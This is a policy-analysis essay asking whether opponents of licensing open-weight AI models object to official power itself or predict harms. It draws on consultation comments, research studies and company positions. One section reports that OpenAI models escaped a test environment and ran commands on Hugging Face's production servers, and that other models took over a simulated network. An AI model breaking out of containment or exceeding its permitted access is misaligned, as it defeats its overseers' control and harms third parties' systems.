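| Trivedi and Meysenburg, for the Open Technology Institute | The benefits of open models outweigh the risks | A commons has value "regardless of efficiency" (Lessig) | Predicted harm. The quotation does not depend on economic results, but it is about private ownership |
| Garcia and colleagues, for Public Knowledge | Open models bring competition, innovation and outside scrutiny | A restricted computer is one on which "remote parties set policies" (Doctorow) | Predicted harm. The quotation could be a rights claim |
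| Hugging Face, on definitions and risks | Wider access helps people find faults, and open weights usually add little risk | Running a model locally gives "full control" | Predicted harm |

None of the three bases its case on an objection to official power, and in two of them the most principled sentence is someone else's. The comments that Aaronson quotes don't rest on that objection either. OpenAI told the agency that keeping some models closed had let it find and reduce risks after release. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, wrote that the benefits of open weights exceeded the marginal risks. Engine, which represents start-ups, argued that open models lower the cost of entering the market, and the software company Databricks expected them to increase innovation, competition and productivity.

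These results say little about the other 300 or so comments. Suppose that somebody had drawn the three in the table at random. Even if 63 percent of all comments did rest on an objection to power, there would be a 5 percent chance of drawing three that did not:

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

The comments are also less independent than they look. The Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge had both signed a letter to the Commerce Secretary that week, along with dozens of other organisations and academics. Both comments borrow the letter's estimate that open-source software is worth more than $8 trillion and its request to be "rigorous in evaluating and targeting the specific risks from openness in AI". Treating the comments as two conclusions reached independently would therefore count the letter's arguments twice.

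### Why regulators see so few principles

Commenters have a reason to present principles as predictions, which officials find more useful. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Their own study, from November 2026, measures how much of this material people supply in comments on AI.

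The researchers found 40 federal consultations, from ten agencies, that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed short comments, mass campaigns and unreadable files. They used an AI model to extract the citations from these comments and tested it against 4,813 passages they had marked by hand. They then sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Websites made up more than half.

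Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Individuals cited 38 percent fewer sources than businesses. About 42 percent of the research citations were to papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed. More than half of the 779 organisations in one part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations.

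The researchers had wondered whether companies flood regulators with technical material, and these figures suggest that they don't, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues also describe civil-society groups as "honest brokers" who widen officials' choices, but the evidence for that is weaker. A group can cite many kinds of source to support one conclusion, and the researchers did not record which conclusions the commenters favoured or what each citation was for.

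The main problem with using a study of citations to find objections to power is that it misses arguments made without citations. A forecast that licensing will slow research needs evidence, but someone who writes that no official should be able to stop a publication at will has made a complete argument and may have nothing to cite. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that people also offer moral reasoning and personal experience, but they did not count either.

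They also dropped 10,452 comments that ran to less than two pages, 80 percent of them from individuals, because earlier research had found that such comments rarely contain much substance. Blunt statements of principle seem most likely in these short comments, since "what I run on my own computer is my business" takes up only one line. The rule is sensible for a study of citations, but it could remove most of the evidence from a study of principles.

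Removing campaign letters can also discard claims about rights. Tran and colleagues print two nearly identical letters, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both writers expect AI to destroy their livelihoods, which is a predicted harm. They also complain that companies took their work without consent or payment, which would wrong them even if they never lost a client. The letters are not about AI licensing, but they show that people who copy a template can still be making a claim about rights.

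### What AI models get wrong when they sort comments

A modern AI model can read every comment in an afternoon, including the short ones, so one could be used to sort them. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They used 1,260 comments about an unrelated rule on what food shops had to stock if they accepted food stamps.

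The models were good at deciding whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. They agreed with human labels on 91 to 96 percent of a validation set of 150 comments. This is the kind of judgement that Ball needed, and the result is fairly reassuring about his figure. If a model misreads 6 percent of the comments on each side and reports 80 percent support, the true share *p* satisfies

0.94*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*) = 0.80, so *p* ≈ 0.84

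Errors of that size would not explain why Ball's own impression was as low as 70 percent. His suspicion about ambiguous comments seems a more plausible explanation, since a commenter who wants openness with "appropriate safeguards" could be counted on either side. Ball also used models from 2024 and gave one of them all the comments at once, so the error may have been larger.

The models did much worse when they had to name a comment's main argument. Najera and colleagues gave them a list of 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for the same comments. The best model chose the right category 70 percent of the time, and the worst did so 41 percent of the time. All four agreed on only 30 percent of the comments. When the models could invent their own categories, they agreed on 1.4 percent.

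Najera and colleagues attribute some of this to the comments themselves, many of which make several arguments at once and have no single correct label. A human annotator labelled 40 comments and, after seeing what the models had written, changed 21 of the labels, 12 of them to a reading that a model had already given. This evidence comes from one set of comments and one annotator, so the exact figures may not carry over to AI policy. But people use the same words to object to arbitrary power and to predict abuse, so these are probably harder to tell apart than nutrition and food access.

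Errors like these distort results most when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 33 of the 326 comments, about 10 percent, contain an objection to power as such. A model that catches 70 percent of them finds 23. If it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 293, it adds 29 false ones. The researcher would report 52 objections, or 16 percent, and more than half of them would be mistakes.

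Another study from November 2026 had better results. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used AI models to extract 13.6 million separate claims from 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies over ten years. Human annotators checked 50 labels from each of 11 steps in the process and found 95 percent correct, though a separate check of how agencies took up commenters' wording confirmed only 80 percent of the labels. The two studies' results differ partly because it is easier to pick out a specific claim, or to decide whether it matches a passage in a proposed rule, than to choose the most important argument in a whole letter.

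Spangher and colleagues may therefore offer a better starting point for this question. One comment can both make a forecast and state a principle, as Ball's post does, so a list of its claims preserves more information than a single label. Their collection covers NTIA, among other agencies, and they have published the data.

They also had models write their own comments, and most models' comments agreed more with government and industry than with labour unions. The researchers didn't test whether this leaning affects how a model reads other people's comments. It would be worth checking that before using a model to judge complaints about government power.

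### A consultation with a different question

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into President Trump's AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 comments, about 30 times as many as the 2024 consultation received. Ball later joined that office and helped draft the plan, which came out in July 2025 and encouraged open models.

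The office asked people which policy actions they considered most important, rather than asking them to weigh risks against benefits. It suggested some 20 topics, including open-source development, export controls, regulation and intellectual property, and said that the plan should keep burdensome requirements from holding back private companies. Opponents of licensing therefore had more freedom to state a principle, but they also had less reason to do so, since Trump had already revoked Biden's order and the new administration was promising to remove rules rather than add a licence.

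A fall in the share of principled objections between 2024 and 2025 would not show that people had changed their minds, because people tend to complain about a power when somebody is about to use it. A consultation on the June 2026 export controls would have been a better comparison for the 2025 comments, but the government did not hold one.

### What a sound count would need

A researcher might as well read all 326 comments from the 2024 consultation, because a random sample would need about 177 of them to give a margin of error of five percentage points. The comments total half a million words, which would take about 33 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Coding is slower, but two people could finish in a few weeks. For the 10,000 comments of 2025, a random sample of about 370 would give the same precision. The researcher should sample individuals and organisations separately, and keep the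 short comments.

Two coders should work independently, and should not see a model's labels until they have finished, given how often Najera's annotator changed course. They should also report their agreement in a way that allows for chance. If each coder marks one comment in ten as an objection to power, they will agree on 82 percent of the comments even if they choose at random. Agreement on 88 percent would then sound impressive but amount to only a third of the possible improvement over guessing:

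(0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

The codebook matters most, and the coders should publish it with the passage behind every decision so that others can dispute the decisions. It should require coders to code each reason separately and record whose power the writer objects to. Without that second entry, Trivedi and Meysenburg's worry about large companies would count as opposition to a government licence. The coders also need a rule for quoted lines such as Lessig's and Doctorow's. It would be reasonable to count a quotation only if the writer relies on it for something other than a prediction. The coders should report comments that repeat a coalition's letter both as separate comments and as one, since either count alone would mislead.

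Some comments will be impossible to classify. A person who writes only that the government should stay out of AI may expect officials to do harm or may think they have no right to interfere, and coders can't tell which from the comment. They should put these comments in a separate category and report how many there are. They could also ask the commenters what they meant, except for the 81 who left out their names. In its next consultation, an agency could avoid much of this problem by also asking whether people would still object to a control if they were sure that officials would use it well.

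## Whether positions moved when evidence of misuse and benefit changed

In July 2024, NTIA advised against restricting open weights based on the evidence available then. AI models have since become much better at breaking into computers, and open models have nearly caught up with closed ones. Anyone who opposed controls because of a forecast should become more willing to restrict open models as they become more dangerous, and less willing as they become more useful. An objection based on arbitrary power or rights should not change, because it does not depend on how much harm or good the models do.

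A change of position is only a rough guide to whether someone objects to power or to predicted harms, because a greater danger can outweigh an objection to power without removing it. New evidence can also be irrelevant to the harm an opponent predicts. For example, evidence that models can break into networks does not show whether a licensing office would favour its friends. People also change their positions for other reasons, such as a new job, a new competitor or a different proposal. Buterin began planning for a worldwide chip pause after hearing an argument about timing, and the Center for American Progress grew more worried about presidential power after the president changed.

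### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to judge evidence of misuse a month before NTIA's deadline. The 25 authors included employees of Hugging Face and Meta, though they did not speak for their employers. To estimate marginal risk, the extra risk that open models add, an analyst takes six steps:

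1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. It also worked through two cases. It found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a phone, and users can easily get around the safeguards. For software that finds security flaws automatically, it found the marginal risk low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models.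 According to the paper, there was also no known evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models.

The finding on security flaws rested on three assumptions: that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone who relied on the finding therefore knew in advance what would undermine it.

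The framework has no step for weighing benefits against risks, as its authors acknowledge, so two people can agree on the marginal risk of a model and still disagree about whether to publish it. The choice of comparison also matters. Suppose that each new open model adds 5 percent to the risk that existed just before its release. No single release looks alarming, but after 20 of them the risk has grown to

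1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its original level

Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, so an analyst can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed date.

One of the benefits they list would remain whatever the evidence about misuse showed. People who download an open model can decide for themselves what it may do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides that unilaterally. This could be an objection to a company's unchecked power, but they present it as one benefit among several.

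### What changed, and for which models

Most of the new evidence of danger comes from closed models. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, is closed, as were the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) says those models combined several previously unknown software flaws during an internal test, escaped the test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two more closed OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

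These results matter for open weights because open models reach the same abilities later. The institute also measured this delay for hacking ability, and Glenn's *Build an American Third-Path for AI* quotes the finding. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer figure held, an open model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

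The best-known evidence about open models themselves is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that independent measures place it within one generation of the American frontier. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, so running it would require 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and would cost $140 an hour at the earlier rate. Compression would reduce both the number of chips and the cost. The hardware needed would deter a teenager with a laptop but not an organised criminal group, although retraining the model to remove its refusals would take more computing and some skill.

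Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November. They expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They recommend lower thresholds for safety evaluations of open models than of closed ones, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are released. They also found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes a loss of control over AI more likely. Some of them work for Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, so commercial interest does not explain their call for more caution about open releases.

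Evidence of benefits has grown too, though less of it comes from measurement. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with a Chinese open model after American models refused to help. This is a real case of defensive use, but a closed-model company could have prevented the problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer refusals. Stout points out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. He argues that open models running locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing and review logs on billions of devices. DARPA's decision shows that its officials expected openness to help, but it isn't evidence of how much openness has helped.

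Anyone who applied the 2024 framework again would have to raise their estimate of the risk from hacking. Companies can still give defenders early access to their best models, but defenders now have less time before attackers can download something similar. The evidence doesn't settle whether the risk is high enough to justify restrictions.

### Dean Ball

Ball has published enough dated statements to compare his views closely over time. In his Hyperdimensional post on the 2024 consultation, he opposed restricting open models. He observed that they trailed the best closed models by 12 to 18 months, and thought this was already "a reasonable balance between openness and safety". By July 2026 he judged Kimi K3 to be about as good as the best public models of the first quarter of that year, which implies a lag of roughly four to six months. The shorter lag made one of his reasons for opposing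 restrictions much weaker.

Ball did not respond by calling for a ban. In a post of 17 July, which onusoz (2026) reposted in full, he wrote that he might be fine with open models at "this level of marginal risk". He thought they made the world slightly more dangerous, and expected a later model to make it noticeably more dangerous. His conclusion about present models had not changed, but he clearly treated it as a forecast, one he expected better models to overturn.

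His views on regulating the leading laboratories are harder to date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, April 2025) proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteered, and that those developers get protection in return from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Three months later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models. In February 2026, two months before Mythos, he complained in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the public was relying on faith in the laboratories.

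In *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball called the June order an involuntary licensing regime and set out his own reforms. He wanted Congress to adopt state laws that make laboratories publish their safety plans, and government-licensed private auditors to check that the laboratories follow those plans. The government could reward certified laboratories with legal protection or contracts, or it could forbid the largest ones to operate without a certificate. That last option would amount to a licence, even though a private auditor would issue it. It goes further than the voluntary scheme of 2025, but most of the plan is older than the evidence of 2026, and the biggest change was in his sense of urgency.

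He opposed the June controls partly because he thought delays would use up the few months in which a laboratory can recover the cost of training a model, and because companies could not improve their safeguards without large numbers of real users. Both are predictions of harm. He also complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements, which is an objection to arbitrary power. Finally, he feared a future in which a few already powerful groups use the best AI out of public view. He expected this to turn out badly, which is a prediction of abuse. He also thought it inconsistent with a democratic republic, an objection that might hold without that prediction.

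The July post fits poorly with the complaint about unknown requirements. Ball guessed that the administration's best strategy against Chinese open models would be to have agencies issue vague warnings until regulated companies were too nervous to use the models. He wrote that such warnings "needn't be that well justified". He worded this as a prediction and may not have meant it as advice. But someone firmly opposed to arbitrary power would probably object to officials frightening companies with poorly supported warnings, and he did not.

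Dean Ball was already working for OpenAI when he wrote his July post about a Chinese model. He had started there on 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). In the post, he called open models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models, and warned that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models and would benefit if people believed this. However, he held a similar view before the company announced his appointment. In March, in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said that a world where models become cheap commodities would be "really bleak", but he also called open weights an "insurance policy" against a government that might want to control AI for bad reasons. The July post repeats the economic worry but omits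 the insurance argument. His new job is a plausible explanation for this change in emphasis, though a short post about a Chinese model might have left the argument out anyway.

Party loyalty explains less, since Ball served in the Trump White House in 2025 and criticised the same administration a year later. In 2024 he was defending open models, while the June controls covered closed ones, so his opposition to both doesn't show whether his view of open weights changed. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", which suggests that he would want policy to change when the evidence did.

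The administration moved further than Ball. In a draft executive order that leaked about seven months before his essay, it had dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". By June 2026 officials had forced two models offline. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes this as a shift from "innovation first" to a more reactive approach. Ball attributes the shift to both AI progress and the arrival of new officials, so it is hard to say how much of it the evidence alone caused.

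### Meta

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open source necessary for a good future with AI, partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He was more guarded in a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", where he acknowledged the importance of safety and suggested that Meta would be thoughtful about what it made open, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model and promised open ones later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

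On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and said that a version of Muse Spark would follow within weeks. In an essay explaining his thinking, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay's 6,542 words. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

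Meta became more cautious before Mythos, and more open after Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and an incident with its own model. If evidence of misuse had determined its policy, the order would probably have been the reverse. Evidence of benefits might explain the return to openness, since Kimi K3 had just shown how many people wanted a capable open model. Meta might also have judged that these models were safe to publish. Zuckerberg promised that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

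The commercial explanation fits the timing better. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that is behind gives up less revenue by publishing weights, and it gains users and political goodwill. Meta would also have had reason to keep Muse Spark closed in April if it hoped the model would compete with the leaders.

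Zuckerberg's stated reason changed less than Meta's releases did. He warned about concentrated power in both 2024 and 2026, and gave it much more space the second time. But giving everyone a personal agent that runs on Meta's servers distributes access without distributing control, because people use it with Meta's permission. That puts Meta in the position of Pettit's doorkeeper. Publishing weights removes this dependence for the people who can run them. Meta's decision in April to keep its best model closed suggests that Zuckerberg either does not object to the dependence in itself or thought other considerations mattered more.

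### Hugging Face

Hugging Face might have had more reason than anyone to reconsider in July 2026, since AI models had just broken into its servers. In 2024 it had told NTIA that open weights usually carry risks similar to those of other software, and had recommended gated access for some research. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that after the break-in it signed the letter Nvidia published on 24 July. It held to the same conclusion for the same kind of reason, and now had a vivid example of an open model helping a defender.

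Hugging Face may still be taking the evidence into account. The models that attacked it were closed, so a rule on open weights would not have stopped them. Someone who measures marginal risk could reasonably conclude that closed laboratories need better security.

The break-in did provide one argument against open weights. Artzi, an academic who relies on open models for research, writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that when a model hacks into your system, it is useful to have a liable party to turn to, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI knew which models had done it and could stop them. If a stranger had run the same attack with a downloaded model on rented chips, Hugging Face might never have found out who was responsible. Artzi also points out that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. The company therefore had a reason to sign the letter whatever it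 concluded from the attack.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

According to Ball, none of the three leading closed-model companies (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) asked NTIA to restrict open models in 2024, and all of them acknowledged the value of openness. In July 2026 none of them was among the first signatories of the Nvidia letter, and Anthropic did not sign it at all. OpenAI and Google signed days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

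OpenAI has previously changed its mind about openness because of evidence. Glenn recounts that in 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of disinformation and spam, then published it after finding "no strong evidence of misuse". Its record in 2026 is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly.

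OpenAI could hold that view and still sign a letter that accepted protections against demonstrated harms, so it need not have changed its mind between the warnings and the signature. No new finding about misuse appeared in the few days before it signed, but critics faulted the company for staying away, and more of its customers and suppliers signed. That pressure seems likely to explain the timing of OpenAI's signature and of Google's, though Google left little other public evidence of its reasoning in July.

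Anthropic published its position on 27 July, written by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

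Anthropic's conclusion about a ban did not change between 2024 and 2026, but its consistency on compulsory testing is less clear. Since nobody can recall published weights, a test that can block a release works as a licence for any open model it covers. Anthropic can say that this is consistent with its earlier view because the rule would not single out open models, but that distinction would matter little to a developer who wanted to publish weights without permission.

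Amodei's reasons are almost all forecasts. For example, he disagrees with the Nvidia letter's signatories, who expect broad access to help defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly and a defence could take years. He wants models tested before release to settle the question. He also accepts that new training methods might make open models safer, so favourable test results should make him less worried about open models.

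His larger concern is that an authoritarian government could build stronger AI than the United States has. Evidence about misuse of open weights would not change that concern, because he holds it whether or not such a government publishes its models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observes that Washington and Beijing are both focusing more on who may have AI models than on what the models do.

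Critics think Anthropic's commercial interests explain its position better. Anthropic has never published a model's weights, and cheap open models compete with its products. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models while trying to ban everything that makes them good. Controls on chips and distillation would certainly hinder Moonshot. According to Stout, Anthropic had disclosed that Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so it had a grievance against Moonshot as well as a theoretical reason to support the controls.

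On 22 July the White House went further and accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Fable had been public for less than three weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and people Masnick consulted did not see how the company could have distilled Fable in that time. Even if true, the accusation concerns fraudulent access and smuggled chips, and is not evidence that publishing K3's weights was dangerous.

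Commercial interest does not explain everything Anthropic proposes. The compulsory tests it proposes would apply to its own models and could delay its releases. The company also argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. A firm that cared only about removing a competitor would have less reason to make that argument.

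### Standing still for different reasons

Nathan Lambert, who has built open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, opposed heavy restrictions before and after Kimi K3. In April 2026 he accepted that Mythos had very strong hacking abilities, but in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he rejected the conclusion others drew about open models. He recalled that people had given similar warnings about GPT-2.

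Three months later, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5. He still thought that even an open version of Mythos would do relatively little damage, and that a ban would mostly hamper American defenders, since attackers would download Chinese models anyway. But he wanted the best closed models to stay several months ahead, and wrote that an open model alone at the frontier would pose "serious risks".

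Lambert's position did not change, but his argument contains no principle about power. He expects restrictions to fail and thinks present models are less dangerous than people say. His remark about a model alone at the frontier even describes when he would worry.

A person can take evidence seriously and still keep the same conclusion. Say that someone gives a 5 percent chance that restricting open weights would prevent more harm than it causes. They then see evidence that is three times as likely if the restriction would help as it is if it would not. Their new estimate is

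(0.05 × 3) ÷ (0.05 × 3 + 0.95) ≈ 0.14

They still oppose the restriction after almost tripling their estimate, so an observer can't tell them apart from someone who would oppose it at any level of danger.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, did not change his position either. The day after Moonshot announced K3, he warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He expects regulation to serve big companies and to make the United States lose its lead over China. Evidence of hacking ability does not bear on the first prediction, and a strong Chinese competitor could make the second seem more urgent. So although his statement consists of predictions, the news of 2026 gave him little reason to change his mind.

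Stallman's movement also held its position, and it does have a principle. The Free Software Foundation condemned licences that forbid harmful uses in the same year that AI models became able to break into networks. The evidence for this principle is the reasons Stallman gives, particularly his refusal to use a proprietary program that works well. His consistency alone could equally have come from refusing to revise a prediction.

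Objections to power would be easier to distinguish from objections to predicted harms if people said in advance what would change their minds. Lambert, Ball and Amodei have partly done so. The Nvidia letter's signatories asked policymakers to wait for "demonstrated harms" but did not say how much harm would be enough, or whether an attack using a closed model would count if an open model could be used the same way a few months later.

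## Whether stated principles are the reasons people act on

People who object to power as such have a reason to give regulators forecasts of harm instead, since officials find those more useful. A company that expects to lose sales is tempted to cite a principle, since "nobody should hold this power" sounds better than "this will cost us money". Counting the opponents who object to power as such by what they argue in public can therefore give a number that is too low, too high, or right by accident. Suppose that 30 of 100 opponents object to the power itself. If 10 of them write only about harms, and 10 of the other opponents cite a principle they don't hold, the count is still 30, but it includes 10 people who don't object to the power itself and misses 10 who do.

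A chipmaker's staff may object on principle to remote shut-offs that would also hurt sales, so their financial interest doesn't prove that they are insincere. A better test would be whether they also object when the same power applies only to a competitor.

People can also misjudge their own reasons. Psychologists have studied how firmly people hold their principles and how moral views affect their forecasts. None of the experiments described here were about AI licensing, and many participants were American students answering hypothetical questions.

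### How absolute an absolute value is

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people say they would not trade for any benefit. They proposed that such values come from rules about how a person may act, not from concern about results. In their five studies, people who resisted trade-offs also tended to ignore the amount of damage, get angry at the idea of a trade-off and deny that one was needed.

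Lim and Baron repeat a question from that research about whether it is wrong to buy the last share on offer in a company that does something you consider wrong, if somebody else would buy it anyway and the price would not change. People who answer yes object to taking part, whatever the effect. Lim and Baron gave a similar questionnaire to 58 Malaysians, 90 Singaporeans and 66 Americans. They found the same general pattern in all three countries, and no sign that people were posturing.

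In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner tested whether people keep to their protected values when the harm is small or unlikely. In one of their seven experiments, 49 people imagined they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. They considered 12 pairs of a benefit and a harm, such as less child malnutrition and the extinction of a wild plant, at various probabilities. Baron and Leshner called a value protected if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then.

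Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". People who applied a protected value literally would have rejected every risk, but when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, people with such a value approved the wheat in 43 percent of cases. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it in 7.5 percent. In cases without a protected value, the figures were 86 and 34 percent. In another experiment, with 52 people, the number of harmful events also mattered, although people who call a value absolute usually claim that it doesn't.

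Many people who reject licensing absolutely might likewise accept a narrow enough version, though they could still object to the power itself. The wheat experiment, however, tested a different kind of value. People said the wheat was acceptable "only if there is no harm" in 19 percent of cases. They rejected it even without harm in just 4 percent, and only that answer does not depend on the outcome. In another 16 percent, they said they would accept the wheat if they were certain it was harmless, but that nobody could ever be certain. Someone who would accept licensing if officials were certain to be perfect, but says nobody could ever be certain of that, is likewise predicting abuse.

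The harm from the wheat might never happen, whereas a licensing office has power from the day the law takes effect, and only its misuse of that power is uncertain. Making misuse less likely would therefore test whether people object because they predict misuse. To test how firmly they object to the power itself, a researcher would have to reduce that power, for example by having the law cover fewer models or expire on a set date.

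How a researcher or agency frames a question also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making* describes later research in which people with protected values paid more attention to quantities when the task directed them to consider net benefits. NTIA's questions about risks and benefits may have had the same effect.

People keep to some principles even when offered money to abandon them. *The price of your soul* reports an experiment in which 43 people could bid in an auction to change their answers about personal values in return for payment. When they refused to sell an answer, they explained the choice as a matter of right and wrong 73 percent of the time, against 28 percent for answers they were willing to sell. Their refusals were also highly stable 6 to 14 months later. Still, turning down money in a laboratory costs far less than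 giving up a profitable business.

### Why people avoid weighing a principle in public

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react to someone who considers a forbidden trade-off in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They gave 228 participants a story about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Participants rated the director's decision, and the researchers combined some of the ratings into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7.

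Outrage averaged 1.5 when Robert quickly chose to save Johnny, but 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. It was highest, at 5.7, when he thought for a long time and chose the hospital's other needs. In other versions, where Robert had to choose between the lives of two boys, long thought made people less angry, apparently because they felt both options deserved it.

A campaigner who tells supporters "I would accept a licensing office if it saved enough lives" may look disloyal for even considering the trade-off. Campaigners therefore have a reason to sound more absolute in an open letter than in private. They may also refuse to answer a question that asks them to imagine perfect officials, for the same reason.

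Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them about buying and selling things such as votes, organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but the libertarians hardly minded. In their written comments, the libertarians directed most of their anger at "moral busy bodies" who invent injuries to third parties to justify new restraints. There were only 12 libertarians, but their answers suggest that some people consider regulation itself morally forbidden.

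### When a principle produces a forecast

People can also combine principles and forecasts without doing so strategically. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied people who see benefits in an act they believe is wrong in itself. They argue that people often resolve this conflict by changing their beliefs about the benefits.

Three studies used real policy disputes and versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several others. One had 1,567 participants, recruited through the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's website, according to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less benefit and the more harm they expected from it.

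That correlation could also arise because people condemn acts they expect to do harm. So in the third study, Liu and Ditto had people read essays on whether capital punishment is inherently moral or immoral. The essays gave no information about its costs or benefits, but they changed readers' beliefs about both. This is the strongest evidence here that people's moral views can change what they predict.

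In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron uses "belief overkill" for people's tendency to believe that whatever they think is right also has the best consequences. People with this tendency needn't feel dishonest. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence did not support.

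Someone who thinks licensing is wrong in itself may come to believe, as a result, that it also slows research, serves big companies and fails to stop misuse. A reader who counts the reasons in their comment will find three predictions and one principle, though the predictions may all depend on the principle. The predictions could still be correct, and they should be judged on the evidence. Supporters of licensing can make the same mistake, since people who think it reckless to publish a powerful model may overestimate how often others will misuse it.

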